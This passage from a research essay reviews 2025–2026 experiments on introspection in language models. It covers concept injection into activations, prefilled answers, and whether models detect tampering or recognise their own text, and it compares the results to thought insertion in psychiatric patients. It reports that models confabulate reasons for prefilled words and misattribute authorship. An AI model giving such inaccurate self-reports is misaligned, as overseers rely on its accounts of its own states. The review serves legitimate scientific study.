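Mellor's patient could say exactly which thoughts were Andrews's, but Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that language models can detect an injection without identifying the injected concept. They repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two large models that anyone can download, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When incoherent answers were excluded, Qwen detected injections in up to 53.9% of trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. The highest rates for Llama were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, though Qwen had only 30 such trials, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 10%.

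When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Both models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant things. Lederman and Mahowald found no relationship between the wrong guesses and the injected concepts, though one would be expected if the models had partly recognized those concepts.

Lederman and Mahowald then tried to change detection and naming separately. In one experiment, they wrote the concept into the model's earlier turn, so that it appeared to have said "Bread" instead of its usual "Ok". This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. In another, they stopped the injection when the question ended. Qwen detected almost as many injections as before but mentioned the concept much less often, at least when they injected it into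 the later layers.

The timing of the answers supports the same conclusion. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's answers, while correct ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects something unusual and then guesses, and that the continuing injection may eventually push it towards the right word. If Claude works the same way, part of Lindsey's 20% reflects the injection's influence on what the model says next rather than knowledge of what it detected.

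Both changes affected naming more than detection, and no change did the reverse, so this is at most a single dissociation. Choosing the right word is also harder than answering yes or no. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) gives more direct evidence of separate parts. The study asked a model where in the text an intervention had occurred, and identified "gate" components that influence whether the model reports an intervention and "router" components that influence which position it names.

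Another of Lederman and Mahowald's tests raises the question of whether the signal is about the model itself. They injected a concept into a model, showed it a conversation with a different model, and asked whether a researcher had injected a thought into the other model. At many layers, the model answered yes about as often as when they asked about itself. At one setting, the injected Qwen also claimed 29% of the time that it could feel its hands. It agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

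If information is in a system's self-file, it should affect what the system says about itself more than what it says about others. At many layers, the injection affected both equally, so either the model failed to mark the information as being about itself, or the injection only made it more likely to say yes to questions of this kind. At some layers, Qwen reported injections in itself more often than in another model. Lederman and Mahowald took this as evidence that it had direct access to its own states, but they have since lost confidence in that reading. The question about the other model was much longer, and when they asked Qwen equally long questions about itself, it also reported few injections at the early layers. When they asked a short question about another model, the gap shrank but often didn't disappear.

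### An injected thought or a strange prompt

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that Lindsey's test can't distinguish a model that detects a change to its internal activity from one that detects anything unusual, because something unusual happens only on the trials with an injection. They added a condition they call "gaslight", in which they injected nothing but told the model at the start of the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and couldn't stop thinking about it.

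The researchers first let the models choose only between an injected thought and no injection. Google's Gemma 3 27B never claimed an injection when the researchers had done nothing. It claimed one in 10.9% of trials with a real injection and in 48.5% of gaslight trials. The higher rate in gaslight trials may be partly because the model could not answer that the prompt was strange, and the prompt had in fact told it what it was thinking about.

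Singh and colleagues then added a third option, that the researcher had manipulated the prompt. In one version of this test, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama usually detected that something had happened when there was an injection, but it was almost as likely to identify the prompt as the cause as the injection. It identified the prompt as the cause more often after an injection than after a manipulated prompt. Singh and colleagues conclude that such models respond to irregularities in general and that the test gives no evidence that they monitor their own activity.

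The result is weaker evidence against Lindsey than it first appears. Llama reported an injection more than twice as often after a real one as after a manipulated prompt, so its answers partly distinguished the two, though the rates varied a lot between concepts. In their main tests, Singh and colleagues found that Llama detected injections best at layer 2 of 80, soon after the text enters the network. A change made that early might be hard to distinguish from a change to the text itself. Lindsey's best layer was much later, but Singh and colleagues could not repeat the test on Claude because only Anthropic has access to its internal activity.

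A model may have the channel that a self-file needs even if it can't identify the cause of what it detects. A woman who feels dizzy learns something about herself even if she can't tell whether the wine or the boat is responsible. In the trials with an injection, the text was ordinary, so whatever the model detected must have come from its own activity. But the model may treat that signal just as it would treat a strange text, in which case it has information about itself without using it as information about itself.

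Singh and colleagues hold that a model introspects only if it has a representation *of* its own state, which takes more than a channel. They imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number passes a threshold. Such a program could be very accurate without monitoring itself in this sense, and they acknowledge that a model could pass their own test in the same way. Perry would not require such a representation, but the program still has no self-file because it stores nothing about itself, like the simplest robot vacuum cleaner. None of these experiments tests whether a model that detects an injection goes on to use that fact, for example by distrusting its next answer.

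The two sides disagree more about what to call the results than about the results themselves. Lindsey says the mechanism could be shallow and narrowly specialized, and that he has only indirect evidence that the model represents its own state. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that Lindsey defines introspection by what a model can do, and that training could teach models to distinguish injections from prompts.

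Later work has addressed the objection but not settled it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* meets part of their demand for evidence from inside the network, but it too has only indirect evidence that the model represents its own state. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) proposes a way to measure how far a model's reports depend on access to its own states and how far on clues available to an observer. As a check, its researchers used a model trained to notice injections, which distinguished trials with an injection from those without one almost perfectly, even for new concepts. This shows that the method can detect the ability in a model that has it, but not that ordinary models have it.

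### Words placed in the model's turn

Prefilling a model's answer tests authorship more directly. Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but filled in the answer himself with a random word, such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually said the word was an accident, which was correct in that the model hadn't chosen it.

Lindsey then repeated the test, but injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity while it was reading the sentence, before the prefilled answer. The model now often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. In tests with 50 pairs of sentences and words, the effect depended on injecting the matching concept, and it did not occur when he injected the concept after the prefilled word. The model's answer therefore depends partly on a record of what it was going to say, and not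 just on rereading the sentence and working out what it would have said.

Injecting a concept had the most effect on whether Opus 4.1 accepted the prefilled word at a layer just over halfway through the network. Injecting it at the layer where the model best detected injected thoughts had no effect on this. Lindsey infers that detecting injected thoughts and judging prefilled words rely on different mechanisms. In self-file terms, this suggests that the channel and the marking of products are partly separate.

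However, the model's mistake is the opposite of the one in thought insertion. Mellor's patient disowned thoughts that she had produced, which Salje would call a false negative. The model's mistake was a false positive, because it accepted a word that it had not produced. This is more like the mistake of Garbarini's patients, who claimed an examiner's hand as their own. When Lindsey injected nothing, the model correctly disowned the word, which had come from someone else.

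### A model that disowns its own answer

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) got a language model to make a mistake in the same direction as the patient's. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, then asked it whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. When nobody had, the model correctly said so.

As a model reads a request, it stores information about each token that it uses when writing its answer. After the model had answered, G. and Lindsey replaced the stored information about the request with information from a different one, "Describe haggis". The answer stayed the same, but it no longer matched what the model seemed to have intended. The model then wrongly reported that someone had prefilled its answer. They could produce this mistake for all eight topics they tried, including sports, philosophers and inventions,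 though not always with the same timing.

They also did the reverse. When they prefilled the answer with "Haggis is", the model usually reported the prefill, but it stopped doing so when they replaced the stored request with the one about haggis. Across the five topics in this test, the model's probability of answering "prefilled" fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four cases and to 0.16 in the fifth.

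The first of these changes comes closest to thought insertion of all the experiments. The model produced the answer and can see that it is in its own turn, but denies having written it. Patients seem to make the same distinction between recipient and author. The cause also resembles the mismatch in Frith's comparator model. The result shows that a system can attribute authorship by comparing an intention with a product, and that disturbing the comparison can make it disown what it produced, but it does not revive Frith's explanation of the human disorder.

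The model differs from Mellor's patient in two important ways. The model's output does not identify who wrote the answer. The model also seems to make the comparison only when it has to report on prefilling, since replacing the stored request works even just before the report. The patient's thoughts presumably seemed alien to her without anyone asking who had written them.

The same kind of change can make the model either disown its own text or claim someone else's, so a single comparison probably accounts for both mistakes. The experiment does not show that claiming and disowning depend on separate parts. It does show that the model can wrongly mark who produced a text while still reading and describing that text correctly.

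### Saying "not me" and acting on it

If the marking of a text has a function in a model, it should affect what the model does with the text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this with harmless preferences in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. For instance, if a model consistently preferred independent video games to blockbusters, they wrote a passage in favour of blockbusters into its turn, let the model continue, and recorded whether it returned to its usual preference. Afterwards, they asked the model whether the earlier text in its turn came from "me" or "not me".

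Claude Opus 4.5 disowned between 9% and 35% of these passages, depending on where they were placed, and never disowned text the researchers had not altered. A more explicit warning and question raised the rate to 95% for passages presented as the model's reasoning, so the low rates partly reflect how the researchers asked.

Disowning a passage and resisting it were nearly unrelated across models (r = 0.08). When the researchers replaced the opening of an answer, Opus 4.5 went along with it and later disowned it in 28% of trials. In another 12%, it returned to its own preference but claimed the inserted words as its own. When they inserted a complete earlier answer, the first pattern occurred in 4% of trials and the second in 28%. The Claude models disowned more passages when a different model had rewritten them, but the rewriting had little consistent effect on whether they resisted. Resistance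 depended more on whether a passage went against the model's preference.

This looks like a double dissociation between marking and the link to action, but a model that prefers independent games can return to them without registering who wrote the passage about blockbusters, much as a person can change her mind about something she did say. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from real awareness of the tampering. In the trials where the model went along with a passage and then disowned it, the question came only after the model had continued, so it may not have assessed who wrote the passage until then. A better test would put the question first and then check whether the model treated the words it had disowned differently from those it had accepted as its own.

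### Whether models recognize their own writing

A model can also judge whether it wrote a text that appears outside its own turn. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that language models could distinguish their own writing from that of people and other models, and rated their own more highly. More recent results are less consistent. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models, and most scored below 90%, the accuracy a model would get by always denying that it wrote the text when all ten were equally likely to be the author. When asked which of the ten wrote a text, the models did little better than chance.

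St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested between 13 and 21 models and found that their accuracy in recognising their own text depended heavily on the task, including whether a model judged one text or chose between two, whether the text appeared in its own turn or the user's, and whether the text was code. Models also tended to identify whichever text they judged better as their own. Training a model on one version of the task could improve its performance on others, but could also make it favour its own answers when acting as a judge.

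Wang and colleagues found similar shortcuts in longer records of models fixing software. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to identify a successful attempt as their own than a failed one. Claude Opus 4.6 classified nearly everything as not its own, including most of its own successful attempts. This is a poor analogue of thought insertion, because a model that rejects almost everything isn't distinguishing its own work from anyone else's. Opus 4.6 did best of the 14 models on a more controlled test, in which the researchers replaced single answers in ordinary conversations. It ranked a replaced answer as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

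Quality, success and style are clues that another reader could also use. A model that relies on them learns about itself the way Elwood learned from the bulletin board that he had kitchen duty. These studies therefore mostly show that models perform poorly at a task that doesn't require a self-informative channel, and they provide little evidence about whether a self-file has separable parts.

G. and Lindsey found a kind of self-recognition in models' predictions, independent of what the models say. They measured the entropy of these predictions, which is low when a model is confident about the next token and high when many tokens seem likely. When five models read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 questions, each was most confident reading its own. The version of Llama without assistant training was no more confident on its own text. In another family of models, the extra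 confidence first appeared during assistant training, initially only for text in the model's own turn.

A model's explicit verdict on whether someone prefilled its answer doesn't depend on its internal measures of confidence (surprise and entropy), although these reflect whether the model is reading its own text. G. and Lindsey divided the effect of replacing the stored request into a part that overlapped with those measures and a part that did not. The overlapping part left the verdict unchanged, while the other part was enough to reverse it.

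This is better evidence of separate mechanisms than a low score on a recognition test. But the researchers tested the separation in only one direction, because they didn't disable the explicit comparison to see whether the difference in confidence remained.
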